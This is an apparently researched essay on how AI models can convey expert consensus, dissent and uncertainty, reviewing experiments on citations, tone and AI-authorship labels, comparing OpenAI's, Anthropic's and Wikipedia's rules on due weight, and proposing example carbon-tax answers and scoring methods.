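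Labeling only the weak evidence may not be enough, even though a "high" label adds so little. In an experiment that Aslett and colleagues cite, warnings on some fake headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. An assistant that labels weak evidence only some of the time could likewise make the weak claims it misses seem sound.

Words are also safer than symbols for describing the quality of evidence. *Risk communication in tables versus text*, a trial of how to present medical risks, found that readers wanted to know more about the source and quality of the evidence. It suggests explaining both in sentences, and cites research in which experts and the public widely misunderstood common icons for evidence quality.

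### Citations that nobody opens

Citations can make people trust an answer more even when they should not. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each type ten questions into a website that returned short answers from GPT-4. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Some of those shown citations got relevant pages from a web search, and the rest got links picked at random from searches for other people's questions.

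On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. Average trust was about 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, so people noticed some of the mismatch.

The evidence that citations raised trust even when they were random is weaker than the abstract implies. Citations added 0.39 points to trust, but random ones lost 0.27 of that, which left them about 0.13 points above no citations. The analysis also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them, so even the larger differences are less certain than the paper suggests.

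Participants could see a citation's address by moving the mouse over its number, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%). Of the people shown five citations, 58% checked at least one, compared with 25% of those shown one. Answers whose citations people checked got lower trust ratings. This may be because people checked answers they already doubted, as Ding and colleagues expected, rather than because checking reduced trust. People who checked a random citation did not trust later answers any less. They also trusted the answers whose random citations they checked about as much as other people trusted answers without citations (7.55 and 7.73).

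The experiment does not show whether citations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers did not vary or measure the answers' accuracy. Even the relevant citations were weak evidence, because the website searched for them after GPT-4 had written its answer. A reader who mistook them for GPT-4's sources would have trusted the answer partly for a false reason.

Showing the evidence next to the claim might help the many people who don't check citations. For *Stepping into the Margins*, Vasicek, Byun and Seppi (2026) interviewed 13 readers about the footnotes they would like an AI to write. Those who read academic work usually wanted the relevant passage next to the citation, so they could judge the source without looking it up. Thirteen mostly well-educated readers can't represent the public, and what they want may not make them more accurate. But a short passage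 would at least have made Ding and colleagues' random citations easy to spot.

### Detail and tone

Readers can take an answer's style as an unofficial label for how good its evidence is. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied how much detail an AI gave and how confident it sounded. The detailed answers had at least two citations, two key facts and two statistics. Low-confidence answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure", high-confidence answers contained words such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence answers contained neither.

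Each of the 304 participants rated a dozen factual claims and a dozen opinions from 0 to 100, before and after reading the AI's response. On average, their beliefs moved towards the AI's position by 10.6 points when it sounded unsure, 15.6 when it sounded neutral and 13.2 when it sounded very confident. More detailed responses moved beliefs about four points further. Compared with the unsure tone, only the neutral tone made people reliably more likely to change sides.

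People's accuracy on the factual claims rose from 63% to 80%, but the AI was always right about these claims, so anything that made people follow it also made them more accurate. A persuasive style would presumably have moved people just as far towards a wrong answer. The results on opinions are more informative, because the AI supported a participant's view half the time and opposed it the other half. People still moved towards the AI's position by an average of about 11 points.

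An answer's tone of confidence helps only if it matches how likely the answer is to be right. Wu and colleagues assigned the tone at random, so a confident phrase carried no information about accuracy. They cite an earlier study by Kim and colleagues that comes closer to testing whether a matching tone helps. In that study, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on an AI's incorrect answers.

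Expressing doubt can also push people away from the AI's position. When the AI sounded unsure, 23% of responses moved that way, compared with 18% when it sounded neutral. In about one trial in ten, people misread which side the AI was on, and these people were much more likely to move away from its actual position. An assistant should therefore make its conclusion clear even when it hedges.

### AI advice about credibility, and warnings about AI

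An assistant can also serve as a label by judging a post's credibility for the reader. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI*, asked 31 people to rate social media posts about climate change from −5 (not credible) to +5 (completely credible). Participants rated three posts alone, three with advice from ChatGPT and Gemini, and then three more alone. The average rating fell from −1.20 to −2.29 with the advice and was still −1.98 for the last three posts. Participants also cited evidence more often when explaining their ratings.

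Every post paired a genuine scientific map with a misleading headline, so more scepticism was the right response. People who had learned to distrust every post would have done as well as people who had learned to spot misleading ones. The study also had no control group, so it could not rule out that people became stricter with practice or found the later posts less convincing. Liu and colleagues claim a lasting improvement in reasoning but decline to treat the extra scepticism as better calibration. Adding a few accurate posts to each round would have shown whether people could still recognise them.

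Scepticism towards the assistant can make people less accurate. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. Each person discussed the belief with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view and remain truthful. Beforehand, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version included a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

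Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, a reduction in persuasion of 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who saw this warning stayed interested in the conversation, writing more and arguing more.

The warning left people further from the expert consensus, but it might have protected them from a chatbot that was trying to mislead them. The experiment did not test this, because ChatGPT argued only for the economists' position. People responded to the warning even though it contained little information about the answer in front of them. Democrats read that the chatbot leaned right and Republicans read that it leaned left, and both groups became harder to persuade. A warning about a specific weakness in the answer would have given them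 something to check.

### Labels for AI authorship

An authorship label is the hardest of the four to use, because whether an AI wrote a text is weak evidence of whether it is true. In *Label Over Logic* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Some people saw no label, and the others saw one of four labels about who had written the comments. The researchers also gave the comments, with the same labels, to three AI models.

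| Judge and label | Sound comments (1–5) | Comments with a fallacy (1–5) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| People, "AI" | 3.84 | 2.53 | 1.31 |
| People, "AI with human assistance" | 3.84 | 2.59 | 1.25 |
| People, "human with AI assistance" | 3.84 | 3.37 | 0.47 |
| People, "human" | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all labels | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2, all labels | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
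| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all labels | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

The labels hardly affected how people rated sound comments, so the figure of 3.84 is an average across all participants. They had a large effect on ratings of comments with a fallacy. When people thought a human had done most of the writing, the gap between their ratings of sound comments and those with a fallacy shrank by about two-thirds. These people also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less critically.

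The label "Human with AI assistance" was accurate for every comment, but it made people worse at spotting bad reasoning. The false label "AI" left them about as good at it as they were with no label. An accurate label is not useful if readers draw the wrong conclusion from it.

The labels hardly affected the models' ratings, so Nahar and colleagues suggest that people and models could work together. But people who saw no label separated sound from unsound comments at least as well as any of the three models did, so removing the label might help as much as adding a model. Newer models have since replaced all three.

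Lin and Zhang (2026) found an even more troubling result in China in *Visible sources and invisible risks*. They had GPT-4 write eight posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four were correct and four repeated debunked rumours. Some posts, chosen at random, had a red notice above them saying that an AI had generated the text, and 433 people rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5. The table, calculated from the paper's statistical model, shows average ratings relative to correct posts with the notice.

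| | Correct posts | Misleading posts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | +0.21 | −0.63 | 0.84 |
| AI notice | 0 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

Without the notice, people found the correct posts clearly more credible than the misleading ones, but the difference disappeared when they saw it. The notice lowered trust in correct posts by about 0.2 points and raised trust in misleading ones by about 0.7. Trust in correct posts fell more among people with more negative attitudes to AI. On food safety, the notice also raised these people's trust in misleading posts, though by less than it did for other people.

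Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, but also as cold and less able to explain, which hurts a correct one. They did not test this explanation, and their result depends on only four misleading posts. They also acknowledge that earlier research mostly found that AI labels lower people's opinion of a text. For example, Altay and Gilardi found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when they were true or written by humans.

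Several things could explain why these results differ from those of Nahar and colleagues, whose "AI" label did little harm. Readers often need outside knowledge to judge a claim about food safety, but not to judge whether an argument is logical, and those who lack that knowledge have more reason to rely on a label. Lin and Zhang's participants also saw posts both with and without the notice, which may have drawn attention to it. Attitudes to AI may also be more favourable in China.

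Lin and Zhang propose testing a second notice, warning readers that nobody has independently verified the information. It could appear on both correct and misleading posts, and would then help only if it made people examine the posts more closely.

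## Rules and wording for an assistant's answer

An assistant that has found both Lazear's comment and the panel's vote still has to decide how much space to give each and which words to use. AI companies publish rules relevant to these choices. In its Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to describe significant views fairly, make the strongest case for each, and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". If there is no valid opposing view, OpenAI wants a plain answer without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". For example, a model asked whether tall people should be free to play sports should say yes rather than call the question complex.

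Anthropic asks Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Under Wikipedia's policy on due weight, editors should give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. They usually leave the view of a tiny minority out of articles on the general subject.

These rules could lead to different answers about the carbon tax. OpenAI's rule would give Lazear's dissent a little space, because hardly any economists on the panel shared it. Anthropic's wording allows Claude to include the dissent but gives it no particular reason to, since economists largely agree about the cost. Under Wikipedia's rule, the space would depend on how often textbooks and reviews discuss whether a worldwide carbon tax is feasible. They may discuss it often, even though only one panel member voted against the statement about cost.

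OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It reorganised the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Objectivity is still one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them "philosophically and practically similar". His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. The older example about tall people has the same weakness.

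### Why space is a poor way to show proportion

If an assistant divided a 200-word answer in proportion to the vote of 93% to 2%, Lazear would get four words, fewer than the first sentence of his comment. Readers might not notice exact proportions anyway. In experiments by Schmid and colleagues, five vaccine advocates did not reliably offset a denier's effect more than three did. The assistant can instead state the vote in about ten words and then give the dissenter as much space as the objection needs.

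In one of OpenAI's own examples, a user asks whether the wealthy should pay higher taxes. The answer that OpenAI approves has one paragraph on the benefits and another of similar length on the drawbacks, with views attributed to "proponents" and "opponents". Similar space is reasonable for the question of fairness. But the answer also includes the warning that higher taxes could hinder growth and drive wealth abroad. Economists study both effects, and the user doesn't learn how large economists think they are or how many economists expect them.

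*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion of the spec's first version, recommends that a model separate factual claims from value judgements instead of vaguely presenting both sides. For example, the assistant could first report what research has found about wealth leaving a country and how much economists agree, and then set out the arguments about fairness at similar length.

OpenAI's rules on honesty may be more useful here than its rule on attention. Under the honesty rules, an assistant lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change what the user believes. An assistant that has read the panel's vote and writes only "one economist disagrees" arguably breaks this rule. One that answered from a snippet and never saw the vote has not deliberately withheld anything, but its user is left with the same false impression.

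### When acceptance and evidence diverge

Experts usually accept the views that have the best evidence, so OpenAI can often treat acceptance and evidential support as one standard. But in 1985, few specialists accepted the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers despite Marshall's new evidence. Judged by that evidence, the theory deserved more than the one sentence it would get based on acceptance. OpenAI doesn't specify in its rule which should count for more in such a case.

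Wikipedia's rule is clearer, because editors follow published sources even if they find the new evidence convincing. Under this rule, a 1985 article on ulcers would have given the bacterial theory little space and caught up years later. That delay is sensible for an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, since otherwise every enthusiast could argue that their favourite theory had the best evidence. An assistant has a similar reason for caution, because Collins and colleagues easily made ChatGPT present fringe physics as established.

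The IPCC rates the evidence for a finding (limited, medium or robust) separately from the agreement about it (low, medium or high). An assistant can do the same in two sentences. In 1985 it could have written, "Few specialists think that bacteria cause ulcers. The evidence that they do is limited but new, and trials of antibiotics could settle the question." A patient would then have known how unusual the theory was and why it was worth following.

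OpenAI's rule also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Economists and voters may view a carbon tax very differently, and an assistant could satisfy the rule by following either group. Wikipedia's editors go by reliable sources rather than public opinion. This works well for most factual subjects but less well for the ethics of eating meat, where published essays are a poor guide to what people think.

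Often nobody has measured how common a view is, so rules about giving views proportional weight are little help. Wikipedia's editors can discuss a view's weight for weeks, but an assistant has to decide alone in seconds. The closest thing to an instruction for this case is OpenAI's general requirement that the model be forthright about its knowledge and confidence. Here that would mean telling the user that the assistant does not know how many experts hold the view.

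### What readers take "most" and "few" to mean

An assistant that knows the proportions can still obscure them with vague words such as "most" or "some". "Some economists disagree" describes opinion on the minimum wage, where 36% disagreed, but many readers would also accept it for a 5% minority.

The meaning of words like "few" depends on context. In the 1980s, Stephen Newstead and colleagues found that people take "few" to mean a larger share of a small group than of a large one. If an answer says that "few" members of a panel hold a view, a reader who thinks the panel had twelve members may picture a larger share than a reader who thinks it had a thousand. Giving the panel's size would help both readers.

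Small changes of wording can also direct attention to different people. Linda Moxey and Anthony Sanford found that "few" makes readers think about those who do not fit the description, while "a few" makes them think about those who do. Readers expect "few economists disagree" to be followed by why the rest agree, and "a few economists disagree" to be followed by the objections. Both sentences could describe the same vote, so an assistant could make dissent seem more important by adding "a".

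People also mean different things by words for probability. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, asked colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The IPCC defines its probability terms so that readers don't have to guess what they mean. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" means between 33% and 66%. But readers don't always apply the definitions. When David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the authors meant, their estimates were closer to 50% than the authors intended, even when they had the table of definitions. Putting the range next to the word in each sentence worked better, and a later study in 24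 countries found the same.

An assistant should therefore put the figure in the same sentence as a term like "consensus" or "majority view", as in "nearly all of the panel (93%)". This fits the finding by Myers and colleagues that numbers raised people's estimates of agreement among climate scientists. Defining such terms on a company's help page would probably not help much. For a small group, a count is clearer than a percentage, because "one of about 40 economists" shows that a single person dissented and "2%" does not.

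An assistant should not borrow the IPCC's words to describe a vote, because "very likely" would present the share of economists as a probability.

### Six versions of the carbon tax answer

The six answers below are illustrations. The first uses the Chicago panel's real vote and Lazear's real comment. The second and third use invented surveys, and the second also uses two invented studies. The last uses Lazear's comment with an imagined search. Nobody has tested these answers on readers, but some of the choices in them follow from experiments.

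When there is a consensus, the assistant can answer the question, give the vote and then deal briefly with the dissent.

> Nearly every economist on a University of Chicago panel said yes in a vote before 2016. Of those who gave an opinion, 93% agreed that a carbon tax costs less than policies such as fuel-economy rules, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. The main reason is that a tax lets people find the cheapest ways to cut emissions. One member, Edward Lazear, objected that no sufficient tax is feasible worldwide. That is a reason to doubt that governments will adopt one, but it doesn't show that fuel-economy rules are cheaper.

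The last sentence is there because answering the denier was by far the most effective measure in the experiments by Schmid and colleagues. The date lets the user judge whether the vote is still a good guide. Koehler's results are a reason to leave out Lazear's objection even when the answer reports the vote. The answer should include it only if the user is deciding whether to support a tax. If the user asked only which policy costs less, the answer could stop after the main reason.

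Suppose instead that a new survey had found a majority with a substantial minority against it.

> Most economists think so, but a sizeable minority disagree. In a 2026 survey, 65% thought a carbon tax would cost less, 20% thought it would not and 15% were uncertain. Most dissenters argue that drivers barely respond to fuel prices, so the tax would have to be very high. Two studies published this year support them, and other economists have not yet replied to those studies.

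This version gives the dissenters more space because, like Marshall in 1984, they have evidence that nobody has answered. A user who knows this can check later for a reply. The answer avoids "probably", which would present the vote as a probability. It also doesn't count the uncertain economists on either side.

If opinion were split, similar space for each side would be accurate.

> Economists are split. In a 2026 survey, 40% thought a carbon tax would cost less, 35% thought fuel-economy rules would, and 25% were uncertain. They mainly disagree about how much less fuel people buy when its price rises. The tax is cheaper if people cut back a lot, but the rules may be cheaper if they hardly respond.

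Telling the user only that economists disagree could leave them thinking that nobody knows anything, the risk that Dunwoody saw in balanced news reports. The last three sentences therefore identify what the economists disagree about. This probably helps, but none of the experiments on false balance tested it.

For a fringe view, imagine that the user has sent a link to a blog and asked whether it is right.

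> The blog claims that a carbon tax cannot reduce emissions because people never buy less fuel when its price rises. I found no economist who argues this in current research. Studies of fuel prices have repeatedly found that people do buy less, although the immediate effect is often small.

The answer names the source before the claim, because people seem to allow for a doubtful source better when they know about it first. It reports that the assistant found no economist who believes the claim, instead of asserting that none does, since searches miss people. It gives evidence against the claim, and a sceptical user can check that evidence without trusting economists. If the user had not mentioned the blog, the assistant would have had no reason to bring it up.

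Some questions have no agreed experts, such as whether a carbon tax is fair to rural people who have to drive.

> Economists can estimate how much a carbon tax would cost rural drivers, but they have no special authority on whether that cost is fair. Supporters argue that everyone should pay for the damage their own emissions cause. Opponents argue that people without access to a bus or train cannot avoid the tax. Some opponents would accept the tax if the government returned the money to households.

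This follows OpenAI's 2025 guidance for most moral questions, which is to present relevant context without taking a stance. The assistant could add a public poll if it had one, as long as it described the result as what people think. If most voters called the tax unfair, that would matter to a politician, but it wouldn't settle whether the tax is unfair. The assistant also has to choose which positions to include, and another writer might well have included people who oppose all new taxes.

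The sixth situation is the real one for Lazear's point about feasibility, because the panel never voted on it.

> Edward Lazear, an economist at Stanford, wrote that a sufficient carbon tax is not feasible worldwide. I searched for what economists and political scientists have written about this and opened six pages. Some authors agreed with him and others did not. I found no poll or review on the question, so I can't tell how common either view is.

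The answer gives the number of pages the assistant opened, not the number of results it received, because models often answer from snippets. It leaves out how many authors took each side, because a count such as "four against two" could easily shift readers' estimates of public opinion. Seeing four passers-by was enough to shift Flemish viewers' estimates.

Of the six wordings, this one is the least certain to work. The Flemish reporter's warning that the interviews were "non-representative" did not measurably help, and a sentence beginning "I can't tell" might do no better. Unlike that warning, though, it gives a reason, as did Schmid and colleagues' more successful explanation of false balance. An experiment could show one group of readers the whole answer and another group the answer without its last sentence, then ask both groups how many political scientists agree with Lazear. If the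 sentence works, the first group should give a wider range of possible figures.

### Length and hedging

The first illustration is about 90 words long, and someone who asked a yes-or-no question through a smart speaker may not want to hear all of it. A 16-word version would be "Yes. In a Chicago panel's vote before 2016, 93% of the economists with an opinion agreed." This keeps the group, the date and the share. It omits Lazear's objection, but the user still learns that economists largely agree, which would be better than hearing the objection without the vote.

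Moving the vote count behind a link would save more space, but few people open citations, so most would never see it. The count is worth keeping in the answer, while details such as how the panel chose its members can go behind the link.

Hedging is a more serious problem because it can make a clear answer unclear and, as Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues found, push some people away from it. An assistant that knows the vote on the carbon tax should state the consensus plainly rather than write that the tax "may possibly be cheaper in some economists' view". It should hedge only what is uncertain, such as whether the vote is out of date.

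An assistant should say "I can't tell how common this view is" only after searching for a poll, a review or an assessment report and finding none. The sentence is safe for a company because it is hard to prove wrong, and a model might learn to add it everywhere. In an answer about climate change it would be misleading, because several studies have measured how many scientists agree.

### "Fringe" as an insult

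Many readers take the word "fringe" to mean that the people who hold a view are cranks. The bacterial theory of ulcers had very few supporters in 1980. A patient who heard it called "fringe" would have learned little about the evidence, and the theory would have sounded foolish.

The 2025 Model Spec lets a model explain that a theory has no supporting evidence, but tells it to avoid blanket condemnation. It also discourages subjective terms on controversial topics unless the model is quoting or citing someone. An assistant can satisfy both rules by describing the view's support. "I found no economist who argues this" is more informative than "this is a fringe view", and the user can refute it by finding one.

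The word "fringe" is still useful inside a company, for example in instructions to the people who grade answers. Graders need a short name for views that an answer can normally leave out. They would also need the definition, because a grader who called any view they found absurd "fringe" would penalise answers for mentioning real minority positions.

### Who decides what is mainstream

A company that tells its model which experts count can influence what a very large number of people regard as mainstream. OpenAI writes in the 2025 Model Spec that its systems interact with hundreds of millions of people. Readers of a newspaper that defines the experts badly may also see its competitors, but someone who asks an assistant usually gets one answer.

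*Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* asks why a private company should make such decisions alone. The post quotes Alan Rozenshtein's argument in Lawfare that Anthropic's document "lacks a traditional source of legitimacy" because it consists of private norms imposed from above. The objection concerns the whole document, but it applies especially to a rule about consensus, because a government that wanted a chatbot to call its policies mainstream would only need to influence the choice of experts, without changing any facts.

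One alternative is to ask the public to help write the rules for a chatbot, as Anthropic did in 2023 when it invited about 1,000 Americans to take part. According to Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023), they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which the company turned into 75 principles. One of these favoured balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation. Public involvement can make a rule more legitimate, but this one is still imprecise. It doesn't mention proportion, so a model could follow it and still give Lazear as much room as the rest of the panel.

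Outside experts could help make model specs more precise, but they have done little of this work so far. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little independent guidance on how to write them.

The simplest safeguard is to name the group of experts in every answer. An assistant that writes "economists on a University of Chicago panel agree" rather than "economists agree" shows users whose opinions it is reporting. The company still chooses the experts, but users can object to the choice, for example because the panel leaves out everyone at a finance ministry.

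Naming the group doesn't help if the business that deploys the model has changed the rule. The 2025 Model Spec lets developers who build on OpenAI's models override the default of objectivity. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A fuel company could presumably build a chatbot that opposes carbon taxes. OpenAI's policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception, but a user of that chatbot could still read several accurate objections to the tax without learning that economists largely favour it on cost grounds.

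### When the user wants one side

A debating student who asks for the case against a carbon tax doesn't want an essay that keeps mentioning the panel's vote. The 2025 Model Spec tells the model to write such arguments on request. Its example is a case for limiting city buildings to three storeys, and the approved answer begins with the argument. But when a user asks for a case that Stalin was a good leader, the approved answer begins by noting that his regime killed millions. OpenAI does not explain when an argument needs such an introduction.

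For the carbon tax, a reasonable compromise would be to leave the essay alone and add one sentence after it, such as "Most economists who have voted on this think that a carbon tax is the cheaper policy." The student can easily delete the sentence, and a user who asked for one side because it was the only one they had heard of might learn something important from it. Whatever the user wants, the essay should not claim that most economists oppose the tax.

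An assistant should answer from a particular perspective only when the user explicitly asks for it. Newsroom America reports that the 2026 version lets users request a perspective, but the model should not infer one from guesses about what they want to hear. Someone who complains about fuel prices and then asks whether a carbon tax is cheaper has asked a factual question and should get the same vote as anyone else. This matters more as assistants retain past conversations, which could reveal a user's politics even if the user never asked for a partisan answer.

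Writing the rule down doesn't ensure that models follow it. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure how closely its models follow the Spec.

### Scoring an answer

Researchers already have several ways to score how models handle disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three goals. An answer achieves Overton pluralism by covering the defensible views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable at a given time. In steerable pluralism, the model faithfully follows a specified perspective, as it should for the debating student. In distributional pluralism,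 the model gives each response as often as a stated population does.

A model can do well on the first goal while badly misrepresenting how common each view is. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to cover more views by giving each answer a reward:

reward = *a* × coverage + *b* × uniqueness + format

Coverage is the share of views on a reference list that the answer includes. A second model measures how similar each view in the answer is to each one on the list, and each listed view can be matched only once. Uniqueness is the share of the answer's views that are distinct from one another, so repeating a view in different words doesn't raise the score. Format adds at most 0.2 for a consistent layout. The numbers *a* and *b* are the weights for coverage and uniqueness.

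The training improved coverage. One small model, with three billion parameters, averaged 16.6 on a test of coverage with an ordinary prompt and 27.2 when the prompt asked for several perspectives. After training, it averaged 46.7 without being asked for several. But the reward doesn't depend on how many people hold a view, so an answer that presented Lazear's position and the majority's as equals would get full marks for both coverage and uniqueness.

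The reference list could make this worse. Fu and colleagues started with machine-written perspectives that people had reviewed, then used a language model to add more until every situation had at least five. That may be fine for the social dilemmas in their data. If someone made a list this way for a factual question on which experts agree, the reward would encourage the model to invent disagreement.

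Distributional scores address proportion, but most of them don't measure what a user needs. They should score the distribution that a single answer conveys. Wu and Bodhwani instead define the goal as a match between the probabilities of a model's responses and the frequencies of human ones. On the carbon tax, a model could achieve this by telling 93 users in 100 that the tax is cheaper, five that it isn't sure and two that the tax is not cheaper. Its responses would match the vote exactly, but no user would learn what the vote was.

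One could compare the shares of opinion that an answer conveys with the real ones. A standard measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If readers take "economists are divided" to mean 50% on each side, the distance from the carbon tax vote is (|0.50 − 0.93| + |0 − 0.05| + |0.50 − 0.02|) / 2, or 0.48.

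| Answer about the carbon tax | Sides covered | Distance from the vote |
|---|---|---|
| "Economists are divided", with an argument from each side | Both | 0.48 |
| "All economists agree", with the majority's argument | One | 0.07 |
| The vote, with an argument from each side | Both | 0 |

The first answer would do as well as the third on coverage alone. Distance alone is not enough either, because the second answer has a small distance but leaves out the dissent. "Economists are divided" would also score 0.27 on the minimum wage, because it omits the economists who were uncertain.

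Researchers could ask readers what shares of opinion they infer from an answer, instead of assuming that "divided" conveys 50%. They could use Koehler's question, asking how many of 20 similar economists would agree. For the carbon tax, the panel's vote implies about 19. If an answer leads readers to predict 13 on average, it has failed, even if every sentence in it is true.

A good overall score can hide errors about groups. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer an option. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall share of 50% right. An assistant could make the same mistake with philosophers of religion and other philosophers, so a test should score each group that an answer mentions.

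Researchers can't calculate a distance when nobody knows the real shares of opinion, but they could still test whether an assistant admits that the shares are unknown. They could ask it the same question twice, once with a poll among the search results and once without. A good assistant would report the poll when there is one and otherwise say that it can't tell how common each opinion is. Using both versions would catch assistants that always claim ignorance as well as those that always write "most experts agree".
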